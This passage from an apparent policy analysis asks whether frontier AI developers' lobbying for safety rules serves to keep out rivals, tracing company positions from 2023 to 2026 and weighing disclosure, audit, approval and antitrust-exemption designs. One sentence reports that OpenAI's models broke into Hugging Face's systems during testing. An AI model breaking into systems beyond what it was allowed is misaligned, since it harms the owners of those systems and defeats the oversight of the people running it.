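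The wage measure leaves out work that firms send to outside lawyers and accountants. Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which such spending was only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but small firms may rely on outside help more than the average firm in their sector. The measure also misses firms that closed or never opened because of a rule, since they pay no wages. Small firms could therefore have low measured costs and still suffer the most closures, as Singla's results suggest.

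Trebbi and his colleagues also note that some companies stay just below the size at which a costly rule starts to apply. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* recommends phasing out small firms' lower costs more gradually as they grow. A large firm could accept an exemption for start-ups and still benefit from a rule that slows its mid-sized rivals, which are often closer to taking its customers, so accepting the exemption is only partial evidence that the firm does not want to exclude any rivals.

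### How often large firms support stricter rules

Among the hand-read lobbying reports with a clear position, 79% supported stricter regulation. This is the best available figure, although the reports cover all listed companies, not only the largest. Companies probably want stricter rules for themselves less often than that. Macedoni and Weinberger include copyright and duties on cheap imports, so a film studio that wants stronger copyright counts as a supporter of regulation. Companies may also prefer to be vague when they oppose something. If all the unclear reports were counted as opposition, the share in favour would fall to 46%.

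*Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2026) measures spending on climate policy, where the rules often do bind the companies themselves. Listed American firms spent an average of $195,000 a year lobbying for climate policy and $267,000 against it, so about 42% of the money supported it. The firms lobbying in favour had more green innovation, and those lobbying against had more carbon-intensive businesses. Support for regulation is evidently common, perhaps in close to half of the cases where a large company takes a side.

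This makes a firm's support for a rule weaker evidence that it wants to exclude rivals. Suppose 20 of 100 large firms want to use a rule to exclude rivals, and 18 of those 20 support it. If only 8 of the other 80 support it, then 18 of the 26 supporters, or 69%, want to exclude rivals. If 40 of the other 80 support it for other reasons, the share falls to 18 of 58, or 31%. Knowing that a firm supports the rule then raises the probability that it wants to exclude rivals only from 20% to 31%.

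A rarer action would be stronger evidence of motive. If 8 of the 20 firms that want to exclude rivals asked legislators to remove an exemption for small firms, and only 4 of the other 80 did, two-thirds of the firms that asked (8 of 12) would want to exclude rivals.

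## What AI companies have asked of regulators, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, asked for regulation much earlier in their history than Philip Morris did. The leading ones wanted binding rules in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Critics still accuse them of following the older pattern of supporting regulation to keep out rivals. Outsiders have no archive of the companies' private lobbying papers, so the evidence is mostly letters to legislators, published proposals and election spending.

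### OpenAI

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a paper on the EU's draft AI Act. In the paper, which Time magazine later obtained, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as its GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", the category with the strictest rules short of a ban.

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could take the licence away. Eight days later, in London, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

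These positions can be reconciled. Altman and two colleagues wrote that month that existing AI systems were about as risky as other internet technologies, and that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. The licence would therefore have applied mainly to future models, while the European rules threatened products that OpenAI already sold.

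In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to require developers of very expensive models to adopt safety plans and to make them liable for catastrophes. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener but stressed that it supported federal regulation. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), OpenAI argued that the bill could drive talent out of California and that the country needed a "clear federal framework". Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

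In March 2025, two months after President Trump took office, OpenAI wanted the federal government to pre-empt state laws and offer companies a voluntary framework instead, Fortune (2025) reported. At the time, 741 state AI bills were pending. OpenAI had earlier asked for binding federal rules, and dropping that request suggests it objected to more than state legislation. Axios (2025) described the leading companies as having moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China.

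That August OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that relied on disclosure, while legislators were debating it. After the bill passed, the company "ultimately endorsed" it, in Gizmodo's words.

By 2026 OpenAI was campaigning for state AI safety laws. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes an effort to pass laws "that the industry can live with" in enough states to set national policy while Congress was deadlocked. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism". OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 315, among others, which requires outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group that had clashed with OpenAI over SB 53,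 told Politico he was pleasantly surprised.

OpenAI wanted the state laws to stay alike. In July, Lehane (2026) warned in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* of "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that would divert resources, especially at start-ups. He wrote that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. But he also wanted federal law to require companies with the most capable systems to undergo independent audits, report incidents, maintain strong security and protect whistleblowers.

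On 9 September OpenAI went further, calling for mandatory national requirements and urging Congress to pass them before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the proposed requirements include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release. Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including one that would set up a state process for approving independent assessors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in what its models could do.

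Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) exaggerates how suddenly OpenAI changed its position, since Lehane had asked for most of the federal requirements in July. But "U-turn" is fair when compared with the company's position in March 2025. Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026) adds that OpenAI has asked California to toughen a state law it once fought. OpenAI says the duties it advocated there include promptly notifying any organisation whose protected systems a company's models broke into during testing. OpenAI's own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in this way in July.

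OpenAI also backed a measure that would require AI companies to undergo outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported.

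### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before their makers could release them.

A year later Anthropic asked California for something weaker. In a letter of 23 July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. It thought the bill should focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Wiener accepted several of these requests, which weakened the bill. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was much better and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Supporters of the bill often cite this letter as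 an endorsement, while opponents cite the July letter as sabotage.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains the preference for milder rules. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore favoured laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. This argument is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2023 testimony.

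In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. That September Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature had passed it. It was slower to back New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said the bill was too broad and its fines could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor replied that it did not cover smaller companies. Amodei now lists RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic helped pass.

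The June 2026 essay returned to testing before release. Amodei compared AI models to aeroplanes and proposed that

- qualified third parties test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power;
- the tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse;
- the government have the power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

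He said this was because the dangers had since become undeniable, and cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to limit the state's power to intervene before a catastrophe, but it was now asking for the federal government to have such a power.

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

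*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines federal legislation that would add a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

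OpenAI had taken a different position on liability that spring, when it supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. Protection from lawsuits is therefore a plausible motive for OpenAI, as it was for Philip Morris in 2000.

### Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz

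Meta, formerly Facebook, began asking Congress for new internet rules in 2019 but has mostly resisted rules on AI models. It objected to SB 1047, arguing that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But that September it called SB 53, by then a far milder bill than SB 1047, a positive step.

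Google has said for years that governments should regulate AI, but it has resisted most of the stricter proposals. A month after Altman asked for a licensing agency, Google advised the US government to leave regulation to existing agencies. It objected to SB 1047, and in March 2025 it asked the federal government to pre-empt state laws on frontier models. It did sign the European code that Meta refused to sign.

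The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent opponent. It fought SB 1047 and argues that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. It also wants a national law that overrides state ones. The firm's interests differ from those of a frontier developer because it makes money when new companies grow, and many of those companies build on open models. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen also sits on Meta's board.

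### Election money

Much of the spending has gone through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers are Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who gave personally. It favours a national framework that would override state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE.

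In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. The group supports candidates who want AI safeguards, and it opposes overriding state laws unless strong federal rules replace them. Leading the Future's 2025 total was more than six times Anthropic's gift. Meta had committed about $65 million to its own super PACs for state elections. In June, Anthropic said it would also put "substantial financial backing" behind its proposals on testing and job losses.

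OpenAI lists RAISE among the laws it has supported, while its president, Greg Brockman, helps pay for a campaign against the law's sponsor. Stan suggests that these positions are consistent if OpenAI cares most about "who holds the pen". A simpler explanation is that Brockman and the company's lobbyists disagree, or that OpenAI accepted RAISE only after New York softened it to resemble California's law.

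### The accusation

Andreessen made the charge in June 2023, using Bruce Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more as part of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. He thought their warnings would lead governments to regulate open models out of existence, leaving a few companies in control of AI.

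The investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has made the same charge against Anthropic since 2025. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, summarises Sacks's argument that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily obey. Sacks also predicts "long queues" of models waiting for approval. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business is already "the father of the regulations".

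The accusation is most persuasive when it grants that the company is sincere. Anthropic can believe its own warnings about the dangers and still propose rules that suit it, since it naturally thinks its own practices are the right ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that he wants the government to impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This resembles Salop and Scheffman's example of a compulsory standard that the dominant firm already meets. For example, Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators and then asked governments to require them of others.

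A company that slows down AI development alone loses customers, as railroads that honoured their pooling agreements did. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Such an agreement would restrain companies already in the market, but it could also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. Karpf thinks that company is Anthropic. Yet he reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI developer, responded favourably, which they had little reason to do if the plan mainly protected Anthropic's lead.

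### The replies

In August 2026, Amodei replied on X to Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker. Kahn quotes him as saying Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". Many of the rules Anthropic has favoured contain a size threshold, based on revenue or training spending, and others cover only the most advanced models. Amodei also said he wanted rules that "leave room" for open models while addressing their particular risks.

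OpenAI makes a similar case. In his September article, Lehane wrote that federal requirements should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and that rules on frontier safety should not be used to restrict open models. Altman said much the same in 2023, so both companies backed the exemption before critics complained.

The exemptions for start-ups are evidence against the simplest charge, that AI companies wanted regulation to burden them. A company with that aim would ask legislators to include start-ups, as the big meatpackers did with small slaughterhouses in 1906. But a company close to the frontier would still have to comply, and so would a start-up that grew large enough to reach the frontier.

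Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, although they have to follow food-safety and labour rules that large chains probably find easier to meet. He is right that regulation and competition can coexist. The comparison is less useful for judging a power to block products before sale, because a restaurant does not need a new permit for each dish. Medicine approval is a closer comparison, and it probably did hold back small firms.

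The accusers' motives can be questioned too, though that doesn't make them wrong. LeCun worked for a company that was giving away open models, and Andreessen invests in start-ups. Musk's position in 2024 also doesn't fit the accusation well. His company xAI was well behind OpenAI at the time and would have had to obey SB 1047, yet he said California should probably pass it, while OpenAI opposed it.

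### Influence used to weaken rules

Many critics of the AI companies worry instead that the companies will get rules too weak to matter. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture might look like in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others.

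Wei and colleagues also asked how companies exert influence. Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned setting the agenda, which includes steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the prestige that companies enjoy among officials. These are counts of opinions, and the interviews took place before any of the state laws on frontier models had passed. Still, they show that excluding rivals was not the main fear among people who followed the subject closely.

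Birhane and colleagues found in 2026 that AI companies often use their influence to weaken rules. This fits the record on SB 1047, where OpenAI, Meta and Google objected to the bill and Anthropic asked for a narrower one.

In his criticism of Anthropic, Karpf doubts that evaluators who work inside a company can stay independent, since they may hope for a much better-paid job there, and he thinks such monitoring fails unless the government enforces it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf and Noah want more government control than the companies have proposed, while Sacks wants less. The same proposals could be both too weak to protect the public and too costly for a new competitor, but critics would need different evidence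 for each claim.

### The test applied to each company

The table applies the first three parts of the four-part test. There are no internal papers from which to judge the fourth, purpose, so the table instead lists requests that would directly burden identifiable competitors.

| Company | Early opposition | Later support | Requests that would burden competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: resisted parts of the EU AI Act, but asked Congress for licences | Yes, in 2026, after retreating in 2024 and 2025 | Bans on Chinese models |
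| Anthropic | No: asked for testing before release in 2023 | Yes, with a milder position in 2024 and 2025 | Limits on chip sales to China |
| Meta | Yes | No, apart from mild praise for SB 53 | None clear |
| Google | Partly: favoured regulation in general, but resisted a new agency and SB 1047 | No clear change | None clear |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes | No, except for a national law to override state ones | None clear |

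No company in the table first opposed regulation and later supported it. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz came closest to opposing it throughout. OpenAI and Anthropic changed position more than once. Both asked for government control over the release of powerful models in 2023, asked for less in the next two years, and asked for strong rules again in 2026. OpenAI's position changed more, because in 2025 it proposed a voluntary framework while Anthropic still supported binding disclosure laws.

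The timing of OpenAI's retreat suggests that it had not asked for licences mainly to keep out rivals. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap open model that rivalled OpenAI's best. If OpenAI had seen licences as protection from competitors, it should have wanted them more after that, but within two months it was asking for voluntary arrangements. The change of president explains the retreat better, because the new administration wanted fewer rules.

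OpenAI did ask for protection from DeepSeek in another form. Its March 2025 submission to the government described DeepSeek as state-controlled and suggested that the United States and its allies consider banning Chinese-made models. Anthropic has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Amodei's November essay backs three bills on the subject, according to Mowshowitz. These are the clearest requests by either company for rules that would hold back particular competitors, and the rules would place little burden on the American companies. Both companies give national security as their reason, which may well be true, but these requests are stronger evidence of an attempt to keep out rivals than the companies' positions on safety testing, which are all that some critics consider.

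Motives other than keeping out rivals explain much of what happened in 2026. OpenAI's preference for matching state laws, followed by a single national standard, suggests that it wants to obey one set of rules. It also had reason to expect harsher rules. Just before the November elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026) predicted in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies would face tougher treatment from Washington afterwards. OpenAI also needed to show that it took safety seriously after the Hugging Face break-in.

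New evidence of danger explains Anthropic's return to stricter proposals better than a wish for uniform rules or a wish to burden smaller competitors. Amodei points to particular models and incidents, and Anthropic would have to obey the rules itself. A wish for uniform rules does not explain its position, since it wants states to remain free to go further than Congress. It is also unlikely to want differing state laws as a burden on smaller competitors, since the state laws it has backed exempt most of them. However, the evidence came at a convenient time for Anthropic, when it was a market leader that could afford to comply.

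## Whom frontier AI rules would keep out

The fourth part of the test is whether a rule made rivals leave the market or kept them from entering it. It is too early to count such rivals in AI, because California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. There are also few firms to count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies building frontier systems at five to ten. For now, the best evidence is the design of each rule and the effects of similar rules in older industries.

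### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains and releases such a model must publish a short report with details such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. The developer must also tell the state within 15 days about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A start-up that adapts somebody else's open model seems to avoid even these duties, because the law covers developers that used that much computing themselves.

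The heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. They must also summarise their risk assessments for each new model and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally.

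New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds and much of the same wording. The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists the main differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones must file a statement of who owns them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that large developers must file the statement before they develop or deploy a frontier model in New York. They do not need the state's permission to go ahead. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring outside audits.

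The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A start-up with no revenue could face all these duties in Europe, while in California it would have to do little more than file a short report.

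These laws and the main proposals follow four designs, which can keep out rivals in different ways.

| Design | Example | Closest historical mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53, RAISE | A standard that leading firms already meet |
| Compulsory outside testing | SB 315 | Laboratory tests for toys |
| Approval before release | Amodei's proposal of June 2026 | Approval of medicines |
| Antitrust exemption | The Banks-Schiff bill of July 2026 | Truckers' right to set rates jointly |

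### Disclosure

The cost of complying with disclosure rules is mostly fixed. Suppose a large developer needs ten people at $400,000 a year each and $1 million a year of outside legal help, for a total of $5 million a year. That is about 1% of revenue for a firm with $510 million, and less than 0.02% for a leading lab with $30 billion. Relative to revenue, the smaller firm pays nearly 60 times as much.

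This ratio overstates the burden. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. If the smaller firm spends $500 million on training a model, disclosure adds 1% to that cost, which investors willing to fund the model would probably cover.

The firm also has little reason to stay below the threshold. If it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it needs another $25 million in revenue to make up for the $5 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year would grow by that much in less than four weeks.

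The largest labs probably pay even less than the example suggests, because they were already doing much of this. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made such plans an industry practice. That makes SB 53 close to Salop and Scheffman's example of a standard that the dominant firm already meets. But the plans are public, so a newcomer can study its competitors' versions before writing its own. The EU requires similar disclosures to go directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so a newcomer would learn less from European filings.

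New York also charges large developers for part of the regulator's costs. If ten developers split a $10 million bill equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the firm with $510 million and a far smaller share for the leading lab. If they paid in proportion to revenue, as cigarette companies pay in proportion to market share, the charge would give the leading lab no advantage.

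### Compulsory outside testing

Congress has several proposals for outside testing. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from June that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill drawn from that draft, proposes audits and public reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In the Senate, Mark Warner has proposed a framework for testing frontier models before deployment.

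Testing a model costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, just as testing a toy train cost the same for a workshop and for Mattel. If an outside test costs $3 million, a developer that releases four models a year pays $12 million, which is another 2.4% of revenue for the firm with $510 million. The total depends heavily on which updates count as a new model, so a vague definition could hurt a small firm that improves its product often.

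A shortage of auditors might matter more to small developers than auditors' fees. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits, but only from 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the delay was meant to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. If a law required audits before there were enough auditors, the auditors would probably serve their largest clients first, and a small developer that could not release a model without an audit would have to wait. Some small meatpackers had this problem after 1906, when the government refused them inspectors.

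The toy law let Mattel use its own laboratories while its small competitors paid for outside ones. Small AI firms would not face that disadvantage if every developer above the threshold had to use an independent tester, because a leading lab could not save money by certifying its own models.

### Approval before release

If a developer needs the government's permission to release a model, delay may cost it more than the tests. The United States has no general approval requirement, but the government has already slowed some releases. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that an executive order asks developers for a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models, and that officials had reportedly considered 90 days. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The government also put export controls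 on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days.

These delays fell on leading labs because they had the most capable models. During a compulsory government review, a leading lab could keep selling its old model, but a start-up waiting to release its first may have nothing to sell. If the start-up spends $20 million a month, a 90-day review would cost it $60 million, twelve times the yearly cost of disclosure in the earlier example.

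Carpenter's work on medicines suggests the start-up would also wait longer. A regulator that had already examined ten of a lab's models would know how the lab trains and tests them, so it would begin the next review with less uncertainty.

Carpenter's other reason for delay is that fewer patients press for a second drug once a first is available. That may not apply to AI. The regulator might review a second model faster because it learned which tests to run while reviewing the first. Approval could therefore be slow for companies the regulator doesn't know, but not for every late entrant.

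### Agreements to slow down

Antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, because this restricts supply much as a price agreement does. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July, would make an exception for AI companies. It would let them share information about certain security risks and agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks. These risks include theft by China and three other countries, help with making weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and systems that people can no longer control.

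Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before starting a delay, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The bill's definition of that phrase allows an "insubstantial" part of the action to have other purposes.

The bill's protection for rivals has gaps. It specifies that the information-sharing clause does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up a market, but it includes no such provision for the clause on delays. The notice to the Justice Department would be confidential, so a competitor might never learn why it had lost access to something. Once the companies had proved their purpose, the government could stop the agreement only by showing that it was likely to increase the security risks overall, even if it harmed competition.

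Just Security's article, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, concludes that abuse is highly unlikely because the companies bear the burden of proof. That burden would deter a sham agreement, but it would be less effective against a sincere one that also protected the companies' lead, because the court would be judging their purpose.

An agreement to slow down would not keep out rivals by itself. If three leading labs postponed their next models by six months, a competitor that had not joined and was four months behind could overtake them. Each member would also gain by secretly continuing to train, as railroads gained by secretly cutting rates, and the bill contains no penalty for cheating. Anthropic seems aware of both problems. According to Lawfare, it has said it expects it would slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

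The agreement would protect its members' lead only if a second rule held back everyone else. Truckers had both after 1948, when they could set rates jointly and entry certificates kept out newcomers. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission worries about the same combination. Godoy reports him saying that when companies want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration shares his suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable if Congress grants both requests, but much less so if it passes only the Banks-Schiff bill.

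The bill could still hurt some rivals directly by letting labs jointly limit who uses their models. Its definition of unauthorised access includes *distillation*, which means systematically querying a model to train another one on its answers. Chinese labs are the obvious target. But all the leading labs could also cut off an American start-up at once if it used the same method, although they would have to connect its conduct to one of the listed risks.

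Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the agencies that enforce it would help. One cited "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Just Security replies that such guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims, and that a formal opinion on a particular plan often takes months.

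Unclear antitrust law can hurt small firms too. Andreessen Horowitz argues in its *Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) that small companies may give up useful cooperation because even an unfounded antitrust investigation is so expensive. The firm invests in such companies, but the point is sound. The Frontier Model Forum, where large developers already share safety information, has no start-ups among its members. A clear exemption for sharing information about dangers would probably help small developers, but the case for exempting agreed delays is much weaker.

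### Open-weight and Chinese developers

The most important competitors of the leading American labs may be developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Just Security cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that these models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months in October.

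With open models four months behind, a 90-day review that applied only to closed models could erase most of a leading lab's lead. Such a lab has a commercial reason to want the same review for open models, whatever it believes about their dangers.

But the same review would be harder for an open model to pass. The developer of a closed model can monitor what users ask and block dangerous requests. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do neither, and users can cheaply remove its training to refuse such requests. A tester would therefore have to judge an open model as if it had no safeguards. A regulator would also have more reason to hesitate to approve it, because nobody can recall the copies if the decision is wrong.

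Some rules could exclude open models altogether. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. If this requirement covered copies on other people's computers, no open-weight developer could comply. Similarly, the live-animal inspection that local butchers wanted in 1889 would have shut out Chicago beef even if the cattle had been healthy.

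The butchers had little evidence that Chicago beef was dangerous. The case against powerful open models is better, because they lack protections that closed models have. Excluding some of them might be justified, as it may have been for some flavoured e-cigarettes, but it would still remove competitors.

Chinese labs can ignore the rules more easily than American open-weight developers can. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model operating in New York, but a company in China that puts a model on the internet has little reason to fear a $1 million fine. The same thing happened with e-cigarettes, where American manufacturers paid for applications and importers sold without applying. Strict rules on open models could drive out American developers and leave their customers with Chinese models, unless the government also stopped American cloud companies from offering them.

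Restrictions on chips and distillation threaten Chinese labs more than safety rules do. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped reduce the lead to 4 to 6 months. The Forum's members would benefit from stopping distillation, so his estimate is not neutral, but the British figures also show a narrowing gap.

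### Does the cost of computing already keep rivals out?

Defenders of AI regulation can argue that the older cases are a poor guide because the computing for frontier AI is already so expensive. A workshop could make a wooden train for a few dollars, so a $1,000 test was a large added cost. A company that needs $1 billion for chips and electricity will not give up because of a $5 million compliance bill. On this view, the rules would keep out almost no one who could afford to train a frontier model.

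The argument is convincing for disclosure rules today. It is less convincing for approval rules, because a long delay can cost far more than $5 million, and it does not apply to a rule that open models cannot meet. It also depends on computing staying expensive. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million now and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run would cost $25 million after four years and about $3 million after ten. By then thousands of companies could afford to cross the threshold.

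Critics of SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill, raised this objection, and legislators responded by adding a second condition that training had cost at least $100 million. When the price of computing halves, a developer can do twice as much for $100 million, so the amount of computing needed to meet a dollar threshold rises automatically. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that RAISE originally had a similar condition. The final version of RAISE replaced that condition with the revenue threshold.

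A revenue threshold protects start-ups better than it protects larger companies in other industries. If computing becomes cheap, a start-up with $50 million in revenue will only have to send California the short report and notice of any incidents. A retailer with $2 billion in revenue that trains its own general-purpose model will have the same duties as a leading lab, even if its model is years behind. The retailer can afford to comply, but it may buy a model from the leading lab instead. In the EU, where the duties do not depend on revenue, the start-up could also face the full set as computing costs fall.

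### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a computing threshold is the wrong starting point. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, was better at mathematics and coding than many larger ones, but it almost certainly used too little computing for SB 1047 to cover it. Computing is also hard to measure. A law has to specify whether to count failed training runs, for example, or the computing used to generate training data, so two states could set the same threshold and still cover different models.

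One proposal is to regulate large developers as companies, perhaps those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. This would help most start-ups, which could easily tell that the law did not apply to them. It would also suit mid-sized developers if the duties concerned the company's procedures, because they would pay to comply once rather than for every model.

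The proposal has a safety drawback, because a company that spends little could copy a dangerous ability from a larger lab's model and remain outside the law. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Regulating only a handful of companies could also give them more influence over the regulator. Callander argues that the first firms in a market are also the first to gain political power. When a newcomer with a different technology threatens to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that suit their own. Newcomers that foresee this will imitate the established approach, so the industry may never try a better one. In AI, incumbents could ask for tests designed around large models that run on the developer's own computers. A different kind of model might be unable to pass these tests even if it was safer.

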